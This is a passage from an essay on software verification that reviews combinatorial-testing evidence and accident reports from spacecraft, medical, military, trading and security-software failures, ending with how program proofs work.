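The saving grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, but LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows 13 tests that cover every combination of any three switches. For the device with 20 settings, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted 48,450,000 ways to fix the values of four settings. Each test covers 4,845 of them, so at least 10,000 tests are needed. Some overlap is unavoidable, and they estimated that about 20,000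 tests would be enough. Covering every combination of values for any six settings takes at least a million tests.

Whether this is enough depends on how many conditions real faults involve. Kuhn and colleagues compared 329 error reports from a NASA data system with earlier studies of other software. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. For a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn's employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since extended the finding to thousands of failure reports, none of which involved more than six interacting variables, according to its *Our Research Program*.

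Testing all pairs in the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft found over 80% of some kinds of bugs but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering groups of four to six, but acknowledges that even this may miss some defects.

The evidence probably also makes faults look simpler than they are. The medical study began with 342 recalls, but 233 of them lacked enough information to count the conditions behind the failure. A failure that needs ten conditions is rare and hard to reproduce, so it is less likely to be explained in a report.

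The method suits programs with a short list of settings. Kuhn and colleagues warned that it may work less well when failures depend on the order of events. A language model, whose input can be thousands of words in any order, is even less like a device with 20 dials. Passing all 20,000 tests also does not establish a failure rate, because the tester does not choose combinations in proportion to how often they occur in real use.

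Settings with a continuous or very large range are also difficult to test, because the tester has to divide the range into groups and assume that the program treats all the values in a group alike. The midpoint fault in binary search depends on little more than the length of the list, so by Kuhn's count it is among the simplest faults. A tester who divided lists into empty, short and long would still have missed it unless one of the long lists had more than a billion elements.

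## Accident reports: spacecraft

Space agencies test their software far more carefully than most companies do, and they often publish a detailed accident report when they lose a spacecraft. These reports show how faults got past people who were trying hard to find them.

### Ariane 5 (1996)

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures how the rocket is pointing and moving. The unit shut down after its program failed to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer because the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value the integer could hold.

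The rocket's backup unit, which had identical hardware and ran the same program, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. As the active unit shut down, it sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer used as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

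The oversized number came from a routine, left over from Ariane 4, that aligns the unit before launch and has no use after lift-off. Engineers had let it run for 50 seconds so that they could quickly restart a countdown that stopped in its last seconds, a feature they used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but its developers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which never got high enough in the first 40 seconds to cause trouble on Ariane 4 but built up five times as fast on Ariane 5.

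This fault resembles the midpoint fault in binary search, except that the Ariane engineers knew about the danger. They had analysed every operation that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were wrong about how fast the rocket would be moving, and a tool that warns about overflow would only have identified risks they already knew about.

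The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements. Engineers also ran many simulations of the whole flight with much of the real equipment connected. They had planned to include the real inertial units, but in 1992 they decided to use simulated ones, arguing that the units would already have passed their own tests and that artificial signals could not match the precision of real measurements. The board considered these arguments technically valid, but objected that a whole-system test should also show that the equipment works together in its new application. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

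The board also criticised the decision to shut the unit down after an error. The Ariane programme had designed its error handling for random hardware failures, after which a backup will probably still work. A backup running the same program gives no protection against a fault in that program. The developers had assumed software was correct until it was shown to be at fault, and the board recommended the opposite assumption.

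### Mars Climate Orbiter (1999)

On 23 September 1999, NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low over Mars, and NASA never heard from it again. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the fault was in a program on the ground. The orbiter used flywheels to control its orientation and periodically fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off its path, and the ground program calculated the size of that push.

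The specification required the result in newton-seconds, but the program gave it in pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so when the thrusters gave a push of 44.5 newton-seconds, the program reported 10. The navigators read this as 10 newton-seconds and underestimated every push by the same factor.

Here the specification was right and the program did not follow it, so a routine check should have caught the error. The orbiter's computer even provided an oracle, since it did the same calculation correctly in metric units and sent the results to Earth, where someone could have compared them with the ground program's. The navigators did not learn that these data existed until long after launch. The board also found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program from end to end.

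The navigators had several more chances to catch the error during the flight. For the first four months, format errors made the program's files unusable, and the navigators relied on emails telling them when the thrusters fired. They began using the files in April 1999 and noticed within a week that something was wrong with the numbers. But their tracking measured only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrusters' push was sideways. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because sunlight on the orbiter's lopsided solar array turned the spacecraft.

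The last planned course correction was supposed to take the orbiter 226 kilometres above Mars. Over the next week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The orbiter could survive down to about 80 kilometres. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre but had not prepared for one and did not attempt it. Later calculations put the true altitude at 57 kilometres.

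The navigators could have met the spacecraft engineers in April to discuss the discrepancies, but they did not do so until four days after the loss. The units error was discovered two days after that meeting.

### Mars Polar Lander (1999)

Ten weeks after losing the orbiter, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. But the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, expresses little doubt that the engines shut down too early.

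Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. In simplified form, the software worked like this:

```
every 10 milliseconds, for each leg:
    if the last two readings both show contact:
        landed = true
    if landed, and the sensor is healthy,
       and the lander has reached 40 metres:
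        shut down the engines
```

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the movement could make a sensor falsely signal contact. In tests, the average false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two readings in a row. A 16-millisecond signal would do so about 60% of the time, depending on when the readings fell.

Two such readings set `landed` to true, and nothing set it back to false. At 40 metres the software checked the sensors, which by then correctly showed no contact, and marked them healthy. That met all three conditions, so the software shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 20 metres per second instead of the planned 2.5. For the next lander, engineers added a line that resets `landed` to false before each check.

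One of the system requirements should have prevented the accident. It prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the ground, a height that engineers later changed to 40, but somebody left it out of the document that the programmers worked from. JPL's board pointed out that the requirement also did not mention false signals, so even a programmer who read it might not have understood its purpose. The testers checked the software against its own written requirements, so they did not test this one.

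The engineers tested what would happen if a sensor became stuck showing contact. The software correctly marked it as faulty and ignored it, which gave them some confidence, but they did not test a signal that came and went.

The team had several chances to discover the problem. On 16 June 1997, a test of the legs showed the false signals. Two weeks later, a group reviewed the landing code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, which might have exposed the fault, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from reaching the software. The technicians fixed the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again.

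After NASA lost the orbiter, more than 50 senior experts at JPL helped look for ways the landing could fail, and they listed a false touchdown signal as one. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, satisfied the experts by describing how it had designed and tested the software.

An engineer eventually found the fault by accident. While testing the next lander, he pressed too early the button that simulated touchdown, then released it. The software later shut down the engines before the simulated landing.

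### Starliner (2019)

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for taking astronauts to the International Space Station, first flew in December 2019, without a crew. The capsule was supposed to set its mission clock from the Atlas V rocket that launched it. NASA explained that a coding error made Starliner read the rocket's clock before the final part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time. According to SpaceNews, the capsule's clock was wrong by 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, Starliner therefore carried out the wrong manoeuvres and missed the engine burn that should have put it on course for the station. Boeing and NASA shortened the flight to two days and cancelled the docking.

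While the capsule was still in orbit, Boeing and NASA reviewed the software for the rest of the flight and found another fault. It affected the thrusters on the service module, which the capsule discards before returning to Earth, and could have made the module hit the capsule after separation. Boeing corrected it in time. Without the clock error, Boeing and NASA might not have done this review, and the capsule might have returned with the fault uncorrected.

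Boeing had tested the software in pieces. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* reported that the company never ran one long simulation from launch to docking. Boeing sent Starliner's computers to Denver to test them with the rocket's systems, but Aerospace America described that as a test of the launch. A clock that is 11 hours wrong can pass a launch test because the capsule doesn't use it for manoeuvres until after leaving the rocket.

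The investigators eventually made 80 recommendations. According to NASASpaceFlight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), 35 were about processes and operations, 21 about testing and simulation, and 10 about software requirements. Only seven were for changes to the software itself. The investigators also wanted an end-to-end test before every flight.

When Starliner later had trouble on its first flight with astronauts, the causes were different. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures, gaps in qualification and cultural problems.

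### Hakuto-R (2023)

In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon. The lander slowed to less than one metre per second in an upright position, as it should have at the surface, but it was still about five kilometres up. Its software had estimated the altitude as zero (ispace, 2023). The lander continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

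The altitude sensor had been working correctly. On the way to the landing site, the lander passed over the rim of a crater, and its measured altitude suddenly rose by about three kilometres. Mehta wrote in *Moon Monday #129* that the software filtered out some abrupt changes in altitude to protect the lander from faulty hardware. The software treated the correct reading as a sensor fault and stopped using the sensor's altitude data.

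The company had changed the landing site after deciding that Atlas, a crater more than 80 kilometres wide, would be more interesting. SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* dates the decision to February 2021, while *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* puts it several months before the launch in December 2022. Although ispace ran many landing simulations, it acknowledged that they did not adequately include the terrain along the route. More simulations of the same kind would not have helped, because the people who prepared them had overlooked the same cliff as the people who designed the filter.

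### Coding slips and mistaken assumptions

Better checking against the written requirements would have prevented only some of these failures. The orbiter's ground program violated a clear requirement about units, and NASA attributed Starliner's clock problem to a coding error. Ordinary verification should catch mistakes like these.

The Polar Lander's software, by contrast, seems to have met the requirements its programmers received. A formal proof based on those requirements would probably have succeeded, even though one based on the original system requirements would have failed. Comparing the two documents would have been easier than either proof and enough to find the missing sentence.

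Ariane's supplier had also followed its specification. A proof that the failed conversion was safe would have had to assume a limit on the rocket's horizontal velocity. With the limit from Ariane 4, the proof would have succeeded and the rocket would still have crashed. But having to state the limit might have led somebody to check it. On Hakuto-R, the filter did what its designers intended, but they had not considered a cliff. On both spacecraft, code meant to protect against broken hardware disabled or ignored working hardware.

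In all five cases, somebody already knew the fact that would have exposed the fault, or could easily have looked it up. Ariane's planners knew the trajectory, and the people who tested the Polar Lander's legs had seen the false signals. The orbiter was sending the correct figures to Earth. The rocket's engineers knew when its clock became valid, and any map of the Moon shows Atlas. Nobody checked the programs' assumptions against these facts, though the decisive tests would have cost little compared with the missions.

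AI systems might be good at this, because they can read every document in a project and do not depend on the right engineer attending the meeting. But they would need the relevant assumptions in writing. The Ariane board found no explanation in the source code for leaving three variables unprotected, and it judged that the volume of documents had hidden the decision from outside reviewers.

### Studies of many failures

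Five well-known failures cannot show how common each kind of mistake is. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, looked for wider patterns, but she also had only five cases. Three were Ariane 5 and the two Mars missions. The others were a Milstar military satellite left in a useless orbit in 1999 and SOHO, a solar observatory that controllers lost contact with in 1998 and later recovered.

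Leveson grouped the causes into flaws in the safety culture, poor organisation and communication, and inadequate technical work. The last group included reusing software without analysing its safety in the new setting, as on Ariane 5, and testing under unrealistic conditions. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), The Morning Paper's summary of her paper, gives the main finding that in almost all software-related aerospace accidents, the software did what its designers intended, but the design was unsafe for the system as a whole.

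Leveson's "almost all" is too strong for her own sample. The Climate Orbiter's ground program did not meet its specification, and the Milstar launch failed because somebody entered a constant with the decimal point in the wrong place. Leveson also complained that several investigations blamed the software without examining how it was developed. Conclusions about causes therefore depend partly on what the investigators chose to examine.

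An older study by Robyn Lutz supports Leveson's view with many more cases. Lutz examined potentially serious or catastrophic software errors in NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) reports 87 such errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. The most common sources were differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. Engineers caught these errors before deployment, so the sample is not limited to faults that caused a famous accident. The study also shows that testing and review can find many mistakes in requirements, though often late in development.

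The Aerospace Corporation, which investigates satellite failures, reported that most come from simple engineering errors, such as an overlooked requirement, mixed-up units or a typing mistake. Defective parts and poor workmanship are seldom the cause. Routine reviews often miss the engineering errors because reviewers can check an item only against the requirements they know about.

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, is the broadest collection. It classifies 55 incidents involving spacecraft and aircraft between 1962 and 2023. In about 85% of them, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. This matters for the design of backups because a silent computer is easy to notice, but another computer may act on a wrong answer before anyone realises it is wrong. Restarting the computer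 often doesn't help, since the program and the data that caused the error are still there.

Prokop attributed 22 of the 55 incidents (40%) to missing code, where the developers had left out a requirement or had not planned for a situation that arose. Such faults are particularly hard to find by checking the program itself. Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by counting the lines the tests run, but a test suite can run every line of the Polar Lander's touchdown code without revealing that a line is missing.

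These percentages describe failures that people noticed, explained and wrote about, and may not hold for software faults in general. In *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), the longer report on the same data, Prokop thanked the teams that searched for credible references on each incident. Faults that engineers quietly corrected probably left no such references, and simple coding slips may be overrepresented among those corrected faults because they are easier to find before launch. If so, accident data would exaggerate the share of faults that come from mistakes in requirements.

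### The Space Shuttle's error record

Accident reports also lack a count of successes. Ariane's developers reused a program without testing it on the new trajectory, but we cannot learn from the accident report how often other teams took the same risk without harm, or how well the reviews usually worked. The Ariane board noted that reviewers on a project of that size deal successfully with thousands of problems.

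The main flight software of NASA's Space Shuttle is the best-known example of a program whose developers counted their errors over many years, so it helps show whether careful checking works. Charles Fishman reported in Fast Company in 1996 that the latest three versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had one error each, and that the latest 11 versions had 17 in total.

The Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Hardware damage killed the crew on two of them. At 95% confidence, 135 flights without a fatal software failure show only that the risk of such a failure was below about one in 45 flights. The error counts are more informative, because the developers also recorded faults found in testing and simulation.

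Those counts include only the errors that people found, and they depend on what the programme chose to call an error. National Research Council's *The Space Shuttle Flight Software Verification and Validation Process* (1993) describes a class of potentially life-threatening errors that officials treated separately because established procedures or the Shuttle's physical limits were supposed to keep them from causing harm. Officials could also grant a waiver to fly with a known error if they considered the risk tolerable. James Orr (2015) later compiled the errors that could have caused the loss of the crew or the vehicle, and had trouble deciding how to present them. Many came from early versions that NASA had released to simulators before verification was complete, and most of these had never endangered a crew.

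The Shuttle's developers also missed faults, one of which delayed the first launch. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned lift-off, the astronauts and technicians could not start the backup flight software on the fifth computer while the main software was running on the other four. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, traced the problem to a small timing error in the main software that had about a one in 67 chance of appearing each time the computers were switched on. Switching them on 200 times would have had about a 95% chance of revealing the error, but testers had little reason to suspect that doing so again would change the result.

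This low error rate was expensive. Fishman reported that the software group had about 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year, or roughly $80 a year for every line of the flight program. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), the group also relied on another 1.4 million lines of code to build, test and simulate the flight software, more than three times the length of the program. That code had to be of the same quality, because a fault in it could hide a fault in the flight software.

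## Accident reports: medical, military, financial and computer systems

Most spacecraft fly once, and their engineers try to finish the software before launch. Systems on the ground often stay in daily use for years while their owners keep changing the software. Reports on four failures of such systems describe very different mistakes, and no single precaution would have prevented them all.

### Therac-25 (1985–1987)

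The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine for cancer. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, installed eleven in American and Canadian hospitals. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documented six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, three of them fatal.

For tumours near the surface, the machine aimed an electron beam at the patient, and magnets spread it to a safe intensity. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on with neither the target nor the filter in its path.

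On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key through the remaining fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the same thing happened. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180. The reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the machine's sensors. The patient died five months later. In April, the same operator made the same correction while treating another patient, who died within three weeks.

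The fault was in the code that set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program was supposed to start again if the operator changed the prescription during that time. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```
watching = true
for each magnet:
    set the magnet, and while waiting for it:
        if watching, and the operator has made a change:
            start again
    watching = false
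```

The last line should have come after the loop. Because it was inside, the program stopped checking for changes after the first magnet. Another part of the program, running at the same time, registered the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam then had the strength meant for X-rays, with no X-ray equipment in front of it. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist, who had worked out how to trigger it with the operator's help, told them to type quickly.

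A different fault caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero, and it added 1 to this variable on every pass through the setup code. Because the variable was a single byte, which cannot exceed 255, it wrapped around to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. An operator happened to press a button during one of these passes, and the patient received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The wrap-around resembles the midpoint fault in binary search, although here it took only 256 steps to reach the limit.

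AECL told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no failures, that would support only a claim of less than one failure per 900 hours. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^−11, without giving a reason.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault, but its protective circuits worked independently of the computer. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these circuits on the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped on a Therac-20 as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use it. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students were triggering the bug by correcting entries in odd ways. The circuits kept the beam off,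 so the fault was only a nuisance on the Therac-20, although it had killed two people on the Therac-25. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as accident reports get, and it is strong evidence for hardware limits. But the circuits also made the bug easy to ignore, and AECL had reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25.

More testing would have found the editing fault if the testers had typed like real operators and measured the beam with an independent instrument. Model checking would have suited both faults because it tries events in every order and the requirement is easy to state: the strong beam must never come on unless the turntable is in the X-ray position. The model would have needed to include the size of the one-byte variable.

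A hardware limit would have worked without anyone knowing about either fault. After the Tyler accidents, AECL planned changes that included a circuit to shut off the beam after one dangerously strong pulse. AECL's quality assurance manager later said these changes would have prevented the second Yakima overdose too, but the company had not installed them by then.

### Patriot (1991)

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A battery of Patriot missiles had failed to track it. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, blamed the failure on a small error in the battery's clock.

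After the radar detected a possible missile, the Patriot's computer predicted where the missile would be next and looked only in a window around that point. The prediction depended on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, it multiplied by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, 0.000110011…, just as one third is endless in decimal. The computer's 24-bit registers cut it off, which made it too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second, and 3.6 million times 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated the effect on the window:

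| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The target was outside the window after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The shift of 687 metres implies a Scud moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres, still four times the shift that put the target outside the window.

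The computer needed only the time between two radar pulses, so rounding alone doesn't explain the failure. If both times are too small by the same 0.34 seconds, the error disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* reports that programmers had written a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast missiles, but had not inserted it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The program therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the result contained the whole error, which would have cancelled if the program had still used the old conversion everywhere.

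A test with the clock set 100 hours ahead would have revealed the problem in minutes. But the Army had designed the Patriot to defend against aircraft and to stay in one place for only a few hours, so it had no reason to run such a test as long as it believed those requirements. A proof that assumed a few hours of running would probably have succeeded, but, as with Ariane's velocity limit, having to state the assumption might have led somebody to check it.

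Israeli forces recorded their Patriots' performance and noticed that the window shifted by 20% after eight hours. The US Army received their data on 11 February. The system loses the target when the shift reaches 50%, which by simple proportion would take 20 hours, but Army officials did not do that calculation. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

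Releasing the correction in stages would have delayed it further. An automatic reminder to restart the Patriot's computer every few hours would have been enough, since a restart took at most 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. But the reminder might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentioned serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds even when they tracked them.

### Knight Capital (2012)

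Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because a technician had failed to copy a program to one of eight servers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) gives the stock-market regulator's account.

Knight's program divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had bought or sold, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the count, Power Peg would not stop sending orders. In 2012, Knight replaced Power Peg with new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to begin, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The setting switched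 on Power Peg on the eighth server, which still had the old code.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth received 212 orders and sent out millions. In 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares and ended up with unwanted positions worth more than $6 billion. To stop the orders, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old code, Power Peg, was still on those servers, so it started running there too.

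The new code was correct, but one of the eight servers was running a different version. Formally verifying the new code would not have caught this, because a proof about a program usually assumes that the intended version is running. A test of the new code on any of the other seven servers would have passed too. A script that compared the files on all eight servers would have found the difference in seconds, and the SEC noted that a second technician could also have caught it.

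Knight had released the code to a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. But orders under the new programme did not begin until 1 August, so this staged release did not test the code. To test it, Knight would have had to send a few of the new orders to each server in turn and check the results.

An automatic limit would have prevented most of the loss. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the software didn't enforce it. At that morning's average rate, the account passed the limit in less than a second. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company took steps against that mistake but didn't ask whether it could stop bad orders in general.

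### CrowdStrike (2024)

CrowdStrike sells a security program, Falcon, that runs partly in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty data file. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. According to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*, the crashes grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and shops.

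Falcon recognises new kinds of attack by comparing activity on the computer with patterns in such files. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definition written for one kind of pattern listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed to read that field. One of the patterns sent out on 19 July had a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st input, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

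CrowdStrike had tested this part of Falcon with 12 automated cases, chosen to represent normal use, and all of them had the wildcard. A separate program, the validator, checked each new file before release, but it also expected 21 inputs and approved the file. By the count Kuhn and colleagues used for combinations of settings, this was the simplest kind of fault, since it depended on a single field. CrowdStrike now tests every field with something other than a wildcard. Loading the file on one ordinary Windows computer before releasing it would very probably have revealed the fault.

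A proof could have caught this fault, depending on its assumptions. An attempt to prove that Falcon never reads past the end of its list, whatever file it receives, would have failed and revealed the problem. But a proof that relied on the definition for the number of inputs would have missed the fault, as the validator did. A much easier safeguard is to have the program check the list's length before each read, and CrowdStrike added such a check within a week.

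A staged release would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company released new versions of the program first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. It did not stage the release of data files, which it classed as configuration rather than code. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to come back online.

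### Limiting the damage instead of finding the fault

Staged releases and automatic limits can reduce the damage from a fault even if nobody found it in advance. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to one machine in a thousand and waited, about 8,500 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A company that can reliably stop a bad change at that point can be a thousand times as likely to release one and still expect the same damage. This makes verification much less of a bottleneck for software whose failures appear quickly and are obvious and easy to repair. A staged release is also a good test because it runs the software on inputs from real use.

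Staged rollout works less well for faults that take time to appear. The Patriot's error took about 20 hours to become serious. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident there, so a month's trial would probably have found nothing. When a failure can kill, staged rollout also puts the people in the first stage at risk of death.

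Somebody must also act on what the first stage shows. The Therac-25 was in effect still on trial, with only eleven machines in use, but AECL failed to make good use of the evidence. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch and claimed to have made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima developed unexplained burns that December, the hospital's staff relied partly on this figure when they ruled out the machine as the cause. AECL told them that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

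Releasing an update in stages takes time, and an update against a new kind of attack protects nobody until it arrives. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, can send a new setting to 90% of its servers within seconds, and its engineers wrote that "the speed is a feature".

Automatic limits need checking too, especially those implemented in software. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson observed that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. But a limit is usually far simpler than the program it guards. For example, a circuit can cut off the beam after one strong pulse regardless of how the operator typed the prescription.

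### Changes, data and operators

The spacecraft losses came mostly from wrong assumptions about a vehicle and its surroundings. On the ground, the software and its surroundings also keep changing, so an assumption can be true when engineers check it and false a month later. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict. At Knight, the change that broke Power Peg did no harm for seven years, until another change switched the function back on. A test or proof of either change alone could easily have missed the danger, which came from the two together.

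Configuration data can be as dangerous as code. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers changed a database's access permissions. The database then produced duplicate entries in a file used to detect bots, the file doubled in size, and the network began to fail (Cloudflare, 2025). InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026) reported that this outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and that a second on 5 December affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for 25 minutes. Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare had released its software in stages but not its configuration.

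Cloudflare spent more than two quarters on intensive engineering to prevent a repeat of the outage. One aim was to replace error-prone manual steps with automatic ones. According to Cloudflare (2026), a change made for this purpose caused another outage in February 2026.

Operators are also part of the system, and their habits depend on how it has behaved before. At one clinic, the Therac-25 reported as many as 40 dose-rate malfunctions in a day. Some of the machine's error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. Most malfunctions did not involve patient safety, so operators got used to pressing "P" to continue. Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg in the 90 minutes before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Four days before the attack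 on Dhahran, the Army warned Patriot crews that "very long run times" could shift the window. It did not tell them how long was too long, because officials assumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

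## Proof projects: from hand-written proofs to proofs written by AI

A proof could have exposed several of the faults behind these accidents, but few organisations could have afforded one. For decades, proving a program correct took experts far longer than writing it. In 2026, AI systems began writing most of the proofs, and several teams proved properties of software that millions of people use.

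### How a proof of a program works

A proof starts by dividing the specification in two. The precondition is what must be true before the program starts, and the postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. In Meyer's specification of binary search, the precondition is that the list is sorted, and the postcondition is that the program returns a position of the wanted value x, or 0 if there is none. Here is the program with the repaired midpoint, numbering positions from 1 to n:

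```
low = 1
high = n
while low <= high:
    mid = low + (high - low) / 2      (rounded down)
    if list[mid] = x: return mid
    if list[mid] < x: low = mid + 1
    else: high = mid - 1
return 0
```

The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant can be that if x is in the list, it is between positions `low` and `high`, inclusive.

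Before the first pass, the invariant is true because the range covers the whole list. Suppose it is true before some later pass, and the middle element is smaller than x. Everything before the middle is also too small, because the list is sorted, so moving `low` past the middle discards only places where x cannot be. The same reasoning works in reverse if the middle element is too large. If the loop ends without finding x, `low` has passed `high` and the range is empty. By the invariant, x could only be in that range, so it is not in the list, and 0 is the right answer. The loop cannot run forever, because each pass removes at least one element from the range.

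A proof tool also requires details that a human reader might skip, such as evidence that every number fits in the machine's integers. The repaired midpoint passes, since it never exceeds `high`. But `low = mid + 1` can still overflow. If the list has 2,147,483,647 elements and x is larger than all of them, `low` reaches 2,147,483,648, one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold. This can't happen in Java, which numbers positions from 0. For the version above, the proof would fail until somebody added a limit on the list's length to the precondition.

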